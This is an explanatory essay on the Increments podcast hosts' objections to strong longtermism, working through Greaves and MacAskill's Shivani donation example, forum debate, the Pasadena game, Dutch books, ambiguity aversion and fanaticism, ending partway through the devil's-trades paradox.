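# The Increments podcast's Pascal's-mugging objection to expected-value arguments for reducing existential risk

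## What do Masrani and Chugg object to?

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments, object to strong longtermism, the view that, in the most important decisions, effects on the far future matter most. Since December 2020 they have made a version of the Pascal's-mugging objection, an argument against choosing actions by multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous payoffs. Defenders of strong longtermism use it to argue for spending on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value. The view developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Catastrophe from artificial intelligence is among the risks that most worry the movement's members.

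Masrani was a graduate student in machine learning at the University of British Columbia when the dispute began. Chugg trained in mathematics and computer science and was once a research fellow at Stanford's law school. Both wrote as supporters of effective altruism who feared longtermism would ruin it.

Masrani (2020) began with "A Case Against Strong Longtermism", a reply to a working paper by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. The essay was online by 19 December 2020, when Masrani added a note about episode 17 of Increments, "Against Longtermism", in which the hosts discuss the same ideas. Chugg followed with a companion essay on 26 December. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum left dozens of comments, and Masrani answered them in three further essays: "Proving Too Much", "The Credence Assumption" and "The Poverty of Longtermism". *A Sequence Against Strong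 Longtermism*, posted seven months after the first essay, presents Masrani's four essays as a series. The hosts returned to the subject in October 2022 with episode 44, *Longtermism Revisited*, on MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

### Shivani's $10,000

The dispute turns on a short piece of arithmetic. The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

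EV = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

where each *p* is a probability and each *u* the value of the outcome it belongs to. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives. Someone who maximises expected value takes whichever available action has the highest total.

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, applied this rule to an imaginary donor, Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to do as much good with it as she can. They first estimated how many people will live in the future. If civilisation lasts another billion years, until the Earth is no longer habitable, and about 10 billion people live in each of those 10 million centuries, the total is 10¹⁷ people. If that future has a 1% chance of happening, the expected number of future people is at least 10¹⁵, or a quadrillion.

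Next they supposed that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would cut the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, or one in 100,000, and that smaller sums would cut it proportionally less. Shivani's $10,000 is one hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, so it would cut the probability by one in 10 billion. Multiplied by 10¹⁵ people, that makes her donation worth 100,000 lives. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets, saves a life for about $3,500 on the estimate the two philosophers used, so $10,000 spent on nets saves about three people.

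Their other example concerns a future world government, which Shivani thinks has a 1% chance of arising within a century. She thinks $1 billion of grants would raise the well-being of the average life under it by 0.1%, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until civilisation ends. On these estimates, her $10,000 is worth 100 lives in expectation, still about 35 times as many as if she spent it on bed nets.

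$1 billion given to AI safety would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by only about 3 in 10 billion to match the nets. The reduction Greaves and MacAskill assumed could be 35,000 times too large and Shivani would still do no worse by giving to AI safety. They conceded that "one could debate these numbers", but held that their argument requires only one course of action with a non-minuscule chance of a lasting and non-negligible influence.

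### The mugger and the name

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which an expected-value maximiser gives up a sure good for an extremely improbable promise of a vast reward. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks this is absurd, but he has to give it some probability and settles on one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected value is 100 happy days, which is worth more to Pascal than his wallet, so he hands the wallet over. If Pascal had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have offered a larger reward. Balfour's sequel, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020), has the mugger use research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential to rob a descendant of Pascal's.

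Pascal is vulnerable because he accepts a principle philosophers call fanaticism, which says that any sure good is worse than a chance of some large enough good, however small the chance. The revised version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) illustrates this with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times more than the safe option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die. Greaves and MacAskill consider this worry one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, but they tentatively conclude that it does not fail.

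Masrani's first essay criticizes the structure of Shivani's calculation without mentioning Pascal's mugging. It mentions fanaticism once, in a list of problems with expected value. Masrani (2021) later included Pascal's mugging in *The Credence Assumption*, in a list of eleven paradoxes that arise within Bayesian epistemology, the view that rational belief consists of credences (degrees of belief expressed as numbers between 0 and 1) that obey the probability rules and change with the evidence. Chugg discussed the mugging as the opening topic of Lövgren's Do Explain podcast episode *Problematic Probability, with Ben Chugg*, and longtermism came up as a separate topic an hour later. "Pascal's mugging" is therefore a fair label for the hosts' argument, but the argument never depended on the analogy.

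### Numbers with nothing behind them

Masrani first objects to the source of the numbers. An engineer programming a robot to cross a room can also use expected values, but the engineer measures the probabilities and learns what each action does by watching the robot bump into walls. The charity evaluator GiveWell likewise based its figure for malaria nets on collected data about nets and deaths. Masrani calls the figures for AI and world government "entirely made up numbers". The calculations look alike when written as equations, which makes it easy to miss that some use probabilities based on evidence and others use probabilities that only reflect people's ignorance.

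He thinks the phrase "in expectation" makes this worse. An expected value is a single number that doesn't show how unreliable its inputs were. Someone who would never claim to know what happens in a billion years can still seriously say that the future holds a quadrillion people in expectation. Masrani goes further and argues that such an expectation does not exist, a mathematical claim that has to be judged separately.

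Masrani and Chugg also object that anyone can adjust the inputs. If *N* is the expected number of future people and *r* is the cut in risk that $1 billion buys, Shivani's donation saves *N* × *r* ÷ 100,000 lives. If a critic argues that *r* is a thousand times smaller, an opponent can cancel the change by making *N* a thousand times larger.

Chugg gave an extreme example in which one person thinks that AI safety work will reduce existential risk by 5% and another thinks 10⁻¹⁹%. Chugg sees no way of telling which of them is right. Even the lower estimate doesn't always favour malaria nets. It makes Shivani's $10,000 gift worthless if there will be a quadrillion future people, but Chugg cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for a possible future population of 10⁶⁴ sentient beings, and with that many the gift is worth 10³⁸ lives. The expected population has to be smaller than 10⁶⁴ because that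 future may never come about, but even if its probability is one in 10³⁰, the gift still saves 100 million people in expectation.

Both hosts conclude from this that nothing could refute the argument. Masrani says it has unlimited degrees of freedom and no data to constrain them, and he turns the method on its users by jokingly inventing a class of "super x-risks" with even larger stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a hazard threatens 10³⁰ beings and $1 billion would reduce its probability by one part in a trillion. By the same arithmetic, Shivani's $10,000 would save an expected 10 trillion lives if spent on this hazard, so she ought to take it away from AI safety, just as she would take it away from malaria nets under the original argument.

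The parody shows that a calculation can yield any answer if its inputs can be chosen freely, but it doesn't show that Greaves and MacAskill chose theirs that way. Bostrom's mugger sets the reward after hearing Pascal's odds, whereas Greaves and MacAskill built their quadrillion from the habitable lifetime of the Earth and a population like today's, before they discussed what grants can do. They also said their case would fail if the effects of a donation fade quickly enough, because the far future would then contribute little to the total however many people it holds. They called this the most serious objection to their view.

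But they argue that even if no current project clearly beats nets, Shivani can pay for research into which projects might, or put her money in a fund until a good one appears. A critic would then have to show that no such project exists, that none will, and that research has almost no hope of finding one. Masrani has a point about this kind of argument. Evidence could count against it in principle, but nobody is in a position to collect that evidence.

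### Two slips in the critics' own sums

Masrani remarked in a footnote that Shivani would not have had to move her money if the two philosophers had assumed "a mere ten trillion people", but this is true for only one of their examples.

| Expected future people | AI safety | World government | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quadrillion (10¹⁵) | 100,000 lives | 100 lives | about 3 lives |
| 10 trillion (10¹³) | 1,000 lives | 1 life | about 3 lives |

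With ten trillion expected future people, the world-government donation is worse than donating to bed nets, but the AI donation is still about 350 times better. The AI donation would be worse than nets only if the expected number of future people were below roughly 29 billion, which is less than three centuries' worth at the paper's rate of 10 billion a century.

Chugg erred in the other direction. To show how little the conclusion depends on the inputs, he cut the assumed reduction in AI risk from 0.001% to 0.00001% and reported that the donation would still be "more than twice as effective" as one to the Against Malaria Foundation. With a quadrillion people to come, it would be several hundred times as effective, at 1,000 lives against about three. The correction strengthens his point that the probability barely affects the answer. But it counts somewhat against Masrani's footnote, because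 a sceptic would have to make an enormous cut to the inputs in the AI example, rather than a modest one, before bed nets became the better option.

### Does GiveWell guess too?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training who defended longtermism in the comments under Masrani's forum post, accepted part of the complaint. He wrote that anyone who used Shivani's reasoning in earnest would rightly face a lot of criticism, but that she is a toy example in a philosophy paper. He also doubted that the line between measured and invented numbers is as sharp as Masrani drew it, since GiveWell's estimates include subjective components. The $3,500 figure supports his doubt. Greaves and MacAskill took it from a GiveWell model, as a median estimate that already allows for how other funders would react to a donation, which no field trial measures.

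Chugg had conceded in the companion essay that the two kinds of estimate differ in degree, but he argued that each further degree makes an estimate more arbitrary and should make us more sceptical of it. This position is better than Masrani's flat contrast, and it keeps most of the objection's force. A life might cost $2,000 or $8,000 to save if other funders react in some unforeseen way, but Chugg's two imagined forecasters differ by a factor of 5 × 10¹⁹.

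The toy-example defence works less well, because Greaves and MacAskill drew practical advice from the comparison. They suggested that the considerations that favour Shivani giving to AI safety might also make it better for Adam, a young graduate, to train as an AI safety researcher than as a development economist. They also expected much of what society prioritises to change if it adopted their views. Although the figures may be illustrative, a serious recommendation like this needs some real figures to support it.

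Linch, a regular commenter on the forum, proposed judging people who put numbers on uncertain events by their track records, since anyone can check how often their predictions come true. Linch added that it is easy to lie with numbers but easier to lie without them. Chugg answered that he would rather judge an argument directly than defer to its author's past success, and that attaching probabilities to unknowable events gives a false sense of security. But he dismisses track records too quickly, because when a premise of the argument is somebody's estimate, that person's record as an estimator is evidence about the premise.

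But Linch's test does not work for probabilities as small as the ones in dispute. Linch allowed that checking forecasts against outcomes becomes somewhat meaningless below some probability, possibly as high as one in 1,000. Greaves and MacAskill say $1 billion would cut the risk by one in 100,000, and Shivani's own contribution would cut it by one in 10 billion. A good record on elections and epidemics may be a reason to trust a forecaster's general judgement, but it cannot show whether the forecaster is right about a number that small.

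When the full series came out, Linch replied more bluntly in the comments on Masrani's announcement. Linch saw no particular problem with the fact that enough fiddling with numbers can produce any conclusion, since fiddling with words can do the same. Any form of argument gives bad results when someone is willing to assert anything. Masrani and Chugg therefore need to explain why numbers are more dangerous than words. Chugg argues that numbers carry unearned authority, so that once an invented credence is listed beside a trial result, readers forget that the two have different origins and the debate becomes a contest over who has the bigger number.

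### "Simply ignore"

The angriest part of the exchange concerned a sentence from 2019, in which Greaves and MacAskill wrote that, for the purpose of evaluating actions, "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" the effects of the first 100, or even 1,000, years. On their view, short-run effects would do little more than break ties. MichaelA (2021) recorded in *Thoughts on "The Case for Strong Longtermism"* that the idea of simply ignoring shorter-run effects also appeared in the paper's earlier abstract.

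Masrani took this as permission to disregard how people treat one another for a thousand years, as long as they believe nothing they do adds to existential risk. Since there will always be a next thousand years, the permission would never expire. His paraphrase left out the words "in the first instance" and "often", which limit the claim to a first pass at ranking options. Even so, the first pass decides nearly every ranking if the effects it leaves out can only break ties.

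Cotton-Barratt offered a milder reading in the thread under Masrani's post, saying that the next century matters a great deal, mainly because of what it leads to. Chugg replied that this seemed to contradict the published text, which was what deserved criticism. Cotton-Barratt then declined to defend a literal reading and said he would add two qualifications: the long run is overwhelmingly what matters rather than the only thing that matters, and nobody can choose well for the long run without thinking about nearer consequences. He guessed that Greaves and MacAskill would accept both. He also called it "justifiably concerning" that people could use strong longtermism to excuse neglecting urgent present problems.

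Chugg's deeper worry applies even on the milder reading. He argues that people make moral and scientific progress by solving the problem in front of them, seeing what their solution breaks, and repairing that. Nobody before the industrial revolution could have foreseen the need for an eight-hour working day. Guessing at the problems of distant centuries takes attention away from the only problems people can get feedback on. Chugg's objection is that people can correct only the mistakes they can see, so he does not dispute the philosophers' assumption, which Masrani rejects, that a benefit counts the same whenever it arrives.

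The June 2021 revision removed the offending sentence. In it, Greaves and MacAskill defined strong longtermism as the view that, in the most important decisions facing people today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They said they did not believe that the available near-term benefits are small in any absolute sense. In their central comparison, they counted only far-future benefits that people can obtain without net harm in the near future, and in a footnote they rejected the idea that the long-term good could justify atrocities.

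Shivani lost her place at the centre of the paper, though not her place in it. She returns in a short section on individual donors, without the sum that turned $10,000 into 100,000 lives. The main calculation now concerns a whole society's spending, in units of $100, and comes with three estimates of the future population:

| Expected future beings | Lives saved per $100 on AI safety | Lives saved per $100 on nets |
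|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 | 0.025 |

Both sides can find support here. Between 2019 and 2021 the headline estimate of the future population grew a billionfold and the conclusion did not change, much as Masrani would have predicted. But the two philosophers also tried an estimate ten times smaller than their original one and reported how it affected their case. On that estimate, detecting more asteroids and preparing for pandemics both save fewer lives per dollar than bed nets. NASA's original survey of large asteroids did better than nets, at 0.05 lives per $100, but that money is already spent. Of the options for further spending that they quantified, only AI safety still saves more lives per dollar than nets.

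They also answered the charge of arbitrariness directly, by giving a set of beliefs under which their argument fails even for AI safety. Suppose that only 10¹⁴ people are yet to live, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that chance. Then $100 spent on AI safety saves a thousandth of a life, which is less than it would save if spent on bed nets. They regard that combination of beliefs as unreasonable, but admit that the issue is contentious and that they have no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety work achieves.

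## Can probabilities without data guide a choice?

Greaves and MacAskill treat the lack of hard evidence as a reason to be careful with their numbers. Masrani and Chugg argue that nobody should use such numbers. They claim that the future has no expected size and that nobody has to hold credences.

### Someone shouts a number

Greaves and MacAskill's first premise is that the future is vast in expectation. Masrani (2020), in *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, replies that this expectation is undefined. He starts by arguing that there are infinitely many possible futures, even if the universe will end one day. You can extend any finite list of possible futures by adding one in which someone suddenly shouts "1", another in which someone shouts "2", and so on without end.

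He then adapts an illustration from the physicist David Deutsch. In an endless row of alternating white and black balls, half seem to be black, so the probability of drawing a black ball seems to be 1/2. But the same balls can be rearranged so that two black ones follow each white one. The black balls never run out, so this pattern can also continue forever, and the probability now seems to be 2/3. Other arrangements give 4/5 or 5/6. If the black balls are futures in which a catastrophe has wiped us out, the probability of extinction seems to depend on the order in which we list the futures. Masrani concludes that there is no such probability, and therefore no expected number of future people.

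Max Daniel, commenting on Masrani's forum post *A case against strong longtermism*, saw two claims here. One is that no probability measure over possible futures exists. The other is that many exist, but nobody has a good reason to pick one over the rest. A probability measure gives each event a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for the whole set of possibilities. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their numbers.

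The claim that no measure exists is false. Give the future in which someone shouts "1" a probability of 1/2, the future with "2" a probability of 1/4, the future with "3" a probability of 1/8, and so on:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1

The probability that the number is even is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Shuffling the list doesn't change this, because each future keeps its own probability when it moves. The balls show only that you can't find probabilities by counting when there are infinitely many outcomes. You can't give every outcome the same probability either, because the total would be zero if each probability were zero and infinite if each were positive, rather than 1. But people often find probabilities without counting. Daniel's example was a radioactive atom, which could decay at any of infinitely many moments. A physicist uses an exponential distribution to calculate the chance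 that it decays in the next ten minutes.

Even with well-defined probabilities, the expected size of the future can be infinite. Suppose the future in which someone shouts "*n*" has a probability of 1/2ⁿ and contains 2ⁿ people. Each future then adds one person to the expectation, so the total is infinite. As a commenter on the forum thread for Masrani's *Proving too much* (2021) pointed out, this happens because the populations grow so fast, and has little to do with the number of possible futures. An expectation over infinitely many futures is finite if the positive and negative parts of the sum are both finite, but two futures are enough to make it undefined if one is infinitely good and the other infinitely bad.

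When a commenter asked whether he thought no measure existed or that we have no way of choosing the right one, Masrani answered "Yup, the latter." He added that this was why the lack of data was the other core part of his case, since data would give people something to fit a measure to. This claim makes his argument more plausible, but it also makes the infinite number of possible futures irrelevant, because two forecasters with no data could disagree just as arbitrarily about a list of ten.

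### Too much and too little

The most common reply on the forum was that the argument proves too much. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posted as elliotthornley, pointed out that there are infinitely many ways to roll a die, since someone could shout any number while it is in the air, yet the probability of rolling a 1 is still one in six. Given a choice between betting that a six-sided die will land on 1 and betting that a twenty-sided die will, you should obviously choose the six-sided die, but you would have no reason to if both probabilities were undefined. Daniel made the same point about his Christmas party. His housemate might walk in and shout any number, but Daniel could still estimate how many people would come.

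Chugg answered that with a die we care only about which face lands upward, so there are six outcomes and a branch of mathematics that suits them. He argued that we can't even list all possible futures. Thornley replied that longtermists can group outcomes too. Humanity either goes extinct before 2100 or it doesn't, and every future belongs to one of those two groups, whatever else happens in it.

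This answers Chugg, but gives longtermists less than they need. You can't infer from a probability of surviving to 2100 how many people will live afterwards, the quantity Masrani called undefined. Thornley wanted only a lower bound, and a further grouping can provide one for the population. Greaves and MacAskill's quadrillion was such a bound, because it counted only one long future and the population can't be negative in the others. But the value of people's lives can be negative, so a lower bound on the number of people doesn't limit how bad the future could be. Shivani also can't learn from either grouping how much her money would change the odds.

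Thornley also offered a choice between betting that the world would have at least 8 billion people the next year and betting that it would have at least 7 billion. Anyone should prefer the second bet, so he thought the probabilities must exist. A commenter called brekels objected that this preference follows from logic alone, since any world with at least 8 billion people also has at least 7 billion. The objection is right, so the dice are Thornley's better example, because a 1 on the twenty-sided die doesn't imply a 1 on the six-sided die.

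Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the argument proved both too much and too little. It would rule out expected values in areas where they have worked well, such as deciding whether to wear a seatbelt. It would also fail if we knew that the universe was finite and would end by some date, because there would then be only finitely many possible futures and every expected value would be defined. He doubted that Masrani would drop his complaints in that case, which suggested that Masrani's real objection was something else.

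Masrani replied that we account for physical limits later, when we give impossible outcomes a probability of zero. For example, we can list rain, snow, hail and a rain of frogs as tomorrow's possible weather, then assign them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. But this method would give zero to all but finitely many of his shouted-number futures because, as other commenters noted, nobody in a finite universe could finish pronouncing most numbers before it ended. One of them offered him a better defence, that a Bayesian can't be certain the universe has such limits. This makes the list of futures infinite again, but we can still assign probabilities to all of them, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

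### The Pasadena game

Masrani had found a stronger example by the time he replied to his critics. Masrani (2021), in *Proving Too Much*, turns to the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek invented in 2004. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the payoff is

(−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ/n

so you win when *n* is odd and pay when *n* is even. The probability of each outcome is 1/2ⁿ, which cancels the 2ⁿ in the payoff.

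| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +32/5 | +1/5 |

Added in this order, the last column approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Now add the same numbers in a different order, with two negative terms after each positive one:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

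If we combine each positive term with the negative term that follows it, 1 − 1/2 becomes 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 becomes 1/6, and 1/5 − 1/10 becomes 1/10, which leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …. Every term is half the corresponding term in the original sum, so the total is half as large, about 0.35. Other orders can give any total, because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity.

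Nover and Hájek argued against relying on the order of the tosses to add the terms, though that order might seem natural. They imagined that the rules are written on cards, one for each outcome, and that somebody drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The game hasn't changed, so the order of the cards shouldn't affect its value. Unlike the coloured balls, this example works, because every outcome has a definite probability and a definite payoff and the game still has no expected value.

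The problem spreads to ordinary decisions. Suppose you are choosing between pizza and Chinese food, and you think there is a tiny probability *ε* that someone will make you play the Pasadena game after the pizza. The expected value of ordering pizza is then

(1 − *ε*) × (value of pizza) + *ε* × (value of pizza + Pasadena game)

This is undefined for any *ε* above zero. Many Bayesians hold that we should give probability zero only to what is impossible, and the game is absurd but not impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, if we accept that the game has no expected value, the rule of maximising expected value applies to almost no decisions.

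One possible solution is to cancel whatever the options share. If pizza is worth *X* + *Z* and Chinese food is worth *Y* + *Z*, where *Z* is the same chance of playing the Pasadena game, you can ignore *Z* and compare *X* with *Y*. A commenter on Masrani's second thread proposed this but doubted that we can usually separate the matching parts. If the chance of the game is one in a trillion after pizza and two in a trillion after Chinese food, cancelling leaves a one-in-a-trillion difference, so the game is still part of the comparison.

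Another reply is to use stochastic dominance, which doesn't require expected values. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of payoff and more likely to reach some level. The Altadena game pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game in every outcome, so it dominates the Pasadena game even though neither has an expected value. But many choices are between options that don't dominate each other. In Shivani's case, malaria nets are far more likely to save at least one life and AI safety is more likely to save a billion, so neither donation dominates the other if we compare only the lives each saves.

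Philosophers have tried more complex fixes. Kenny Easwaran argued that the Pasadena game is worth the logarithm of 2 after all, because the average payoff over a large, fixed number of plays is almost certain to be close to that value. But a similar game, the Arroyo game, has no value even on his account. In *Making Ado Without Expectations*, Colyvan and Hájek examined two extensions of expected-value theory that compare options with each other instead of valuing each alone, and found that neither solves all the problems.

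Masrani is right that expected-value theory has a serious gap, but the gap is no worse for longtermism than for malaria nets. The commenter who raised the timing question saw no reason to think Pasadena games more likely in a thousand years than today. When Masrani said that Shivani was comparing three lives with an undefined number, Cotton-Barratt answered that once you count the indirect effects of bed nets, she is comparing two undefined numbers. MacAskill himself has said that infinite values break expected utility theory. Longtermists may have more reason to worry in practice, since they try to count enormous outcomes, but they can cap the size of the future they consider. Every expectation then exists, and the cap can still allow for a future of 10¹⁵ people.

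Hájek, who helped invent the Pasadena game, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, that for practical purposes we have to be dogmatic and give such cases a probability of zero. Masrani agrees that people, including longtermists, may assume the game away. But he then asks longtermists to defend their assumptions with data or a physical theory, which again turns his mathematical argument into a complaint about missing evidence.

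### Does anyone have to hold a credence?

Thornley also replied that we have to assign probabilities to claims about the future or a clever bookmaker can exploit us. He thought any reasonable assignment would favour longtermism. His example was the claim that humanity will spread into space and 10²⁴ people will live. If you give this a probability below one in a billion, you should be willing to stake £1 billion against it to win £2, assuming each pound matters equally to you. Thornley thought taking that bet would be extremely overconfident.

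The exploitation he had in mind is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In Masrani's version, someone with a credence of 0.9 in a claim and also 0.9 in its negation will pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and another $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. The two tickets cost $1.80 and exactly one pays out, so the buyer always loses $0.80. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the tickets would cost $1.00 and the buyer would break even.

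This shows that something is wrong with holding those two credences together, but not that you need to have credences at all. The argument assumes that your degree of belief is a price at which you would take either side of a bet, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes, you can avoid the loss by refusing to bet. The case is stronger if someone forces you to post odds and an opponent who wants your money then chooses a side, but even then the odds you post need not match what you believe. The argument also doesn't determine which numbers to use, so a credence of one in a thousand that 10²⁴ people will live is as safe from Dutch books as a credence of one in 10³⁰.

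Masrani takes aim at Cox's theorem, a result the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. It says that degrees of belief must behave like probabilities if they meet three conditions:

1. Each belief has a strength that a single real number can express.
2. The strength of your belief in "not *P*" depends only on the strength of your belief in *P*.
3. The strength of your belief in "*P* and *Q*" depends only on how strongly you believe *Q*, and how strongly you believe *P* given *Q*.

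Masrani calls the first condition the credence assumption and declines to make it. It implies that you can rank any two claims by plausibility, even unrelated ones such as "people will live on Mars in 2300" and "snails feel pain". He argues that no law of nature requires this, and that the supposed laws of rationality no longer apply to anyone who rejects it. He is wrong that Dutch book arguments rest on Cox's theorem, since the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched such an argument twenty years before Cox. But Dutch book arguments also treat a belief as a single number, a betting price, so his refusal affects them as well as Cox's theorem.

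Masrani proposes replacing credences with an instrumentalist view, in which probability is a tool to use where it helps. We give a die a one-in-six chance of landing on 4 because that assumption works, and we might choose a different probability if the die fell into sand. The claim that the future is vast in expectation would become a claim that assuming this is useful for some purpose. We could then argue about whether the assumption is reasonable and use data to check whether it helps. For important decisions in his own life, he prefers to talk to people, think of new options and look for flaws in them.

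### Choosing without a number

If Shivani refuses to put a number on the chance that AI safety work succeeds, she avoids false precision, but she must still give her $10,000 to someone or keep it. If she chooses nets, she needs some reason to prefer them, and it's hard to think of a good one that doesn't involve how likely the AI work is to help. Her choice doesn't prove that she secretly holds a low credence, though, since she may not be maximising expected value at all.

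Masrani's own example of criticism without numbers still involves weighing likelihood against stakes, though in words. He says that if you told your family you had taken up drinking and driving, they would steer you toward a better decision. They surely would, without calculating anything. But most drunk drivers get home safely on most nights. The family would object because a crash is much likelier than if you were sober, and because a death is far worse than the cost of a taxi.

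The instrumentalist test doesn't settle Shivani's choice either. She can't check whether it's useful to assume that a grant will reduce the risk of extinction, or to assume that it will do nothing. In the forum discussion, Masrani suggested comparing subjective probabilities only with each other, not with ones that come from data. That would stop Shivani from comparing an invented number with GiveWell's estimate, but it wouldn't tell her how to divide one budget between the two causes. To justify choosing bed nets, she needs another principle, such as a preference for options whose odds she knows.

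Economists call that preference ambiguity aversion. Freitas-Groff argues in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism* that it might not help Masrani. The best-known rule of this kind, from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, uses a set of probability estimates. You calculate each option's expected value under the estimate that is worst for it, then choose the option with the highest result. Freitas-Groff thinks this rule would probably lead to a longtermism focused on preventing long-term suffering.

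Freitas-Groff also warns that ambiguity-averse people will sometimes avoid useful information. This is a real drawback, but his evidence for it is rather abstract. When a commenter called Mau questioned it with a simple example about an urn of coloured balls, he withdrew his own simplified version and relied instead on the more complicated examples in a paper by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, which he described as very theoretical.

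Michael St Jules, another commenter, accepted probabilities but objected to expressing them as single numbers. He wrote that sharp probabilities require fairly arbitrary commitments that can hugely influence the answer, and that two people with the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions because they started from different assumptions. He preferred to use several probability distributions and see which conclusions hold across them. Hájek regards ranges of this kind as a "friendly amendment" to Bayesianism, though he admits that the ends of a range such as 0.5 to 0.7 are themselves suspiciously precise.

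St Jules mentioned Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and a more permissive one called maximality, which rules out an option only if some other option is at least as good on every estimate and better on at least one. What Shivani should choose under these rules depends on her range of estimates. The table below keeps the number of future people at a quadrillion and varies only how much $1 billion of AI safety grants would cut the risk. Her alternative is to save about three lives with nets.

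| Cut in risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved by her $10,000 | Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100,000 | 10 to 100,000 | AI safety | AI safety |
| Zero to 1 in 100,000 | 0 to 100,000 | Nets | Either |
| Zero to 1 in 10 billion | 0 to 1 | Nets | Nets |

Freitas-Groff's prediction therefore fails in this example if Shivani takes seriously the possibility that the grants achieve nothing. St Jules gave reasons to extend the range below zero, since safety work might speed up AI development or make people complacent. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule then implies that she should buy nets. Maximality lets her choose either the nets or the grants, as long as her range also includes a large enough benefit from the grants. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejected maximality as too permissive, but St Jules was not convinced, because what maximality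 permits depends on the particular probabilities.

Using ranges of probabilities gives Masrani much of what he wants. It drops the assumption that every belief is a single number, and it can mean that Shivani has no duty to fund AI safety. But it doesn't make funding it irrational, and she still has to decide which probabilities belong in the range.

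## Should a tiny chance of a vast gain ever decide what we do?

Suppose that Shivani's numbers are right and that all her expected values exist. Masrani and Chugg would still object to how she uses them, because they hold that if a framework for making decisions leads to fanaticism, we should revise the framework. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If we should always maximise expected value, then we should give up any sure good for a chance of some large enough good, however small the chance.
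2. It is absurd to think we should do that.
3. The case for spending on existential risk assumes that we should always maximise expected value.
4. So we should reject the case for spending on existential risk.

Philosophers have found reasons to deny each premise. If there is an upper limit to how good an outcome can be, premise 1 is false, because no outcome is good enough to make up for a sufficiently small chance of achieving it. Some philosophers accept fanaticism and deny premise 2. Others, who would ignore only the very smallest probabilities, can accept the first two premises and deny the third, because existential-risk work may still be the best option under their rule.

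Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) opens with a case that makes fanaticism look absurd, though he denies that it is. You have $2,000 and can either buy bed nets, which would certainly save one life, or fund research into positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. Your donation to the research would have a tiny chance of leading to positronium computers that run infinitely many blissful lives. Even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, maximising expected value means funding the research and letting someone die.

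Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong, but he distrusts it. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Ignoring a 1% chance in these cases is plainly a mistake, but that doesn't show that it's a mistake to ignore a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. His better argument is that every way of avoiding fanaticism has worse consequences.

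### The devil's 50,000 trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². After *n* trades, your ticket gives you 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ.

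| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 1 in 2 |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | about 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |

Each trade takes away a thousandth of your chance and multiplies the prize by ten, so your expected years of life grow almost tenfold. If you keep accepting, you will almost certainly die that night.

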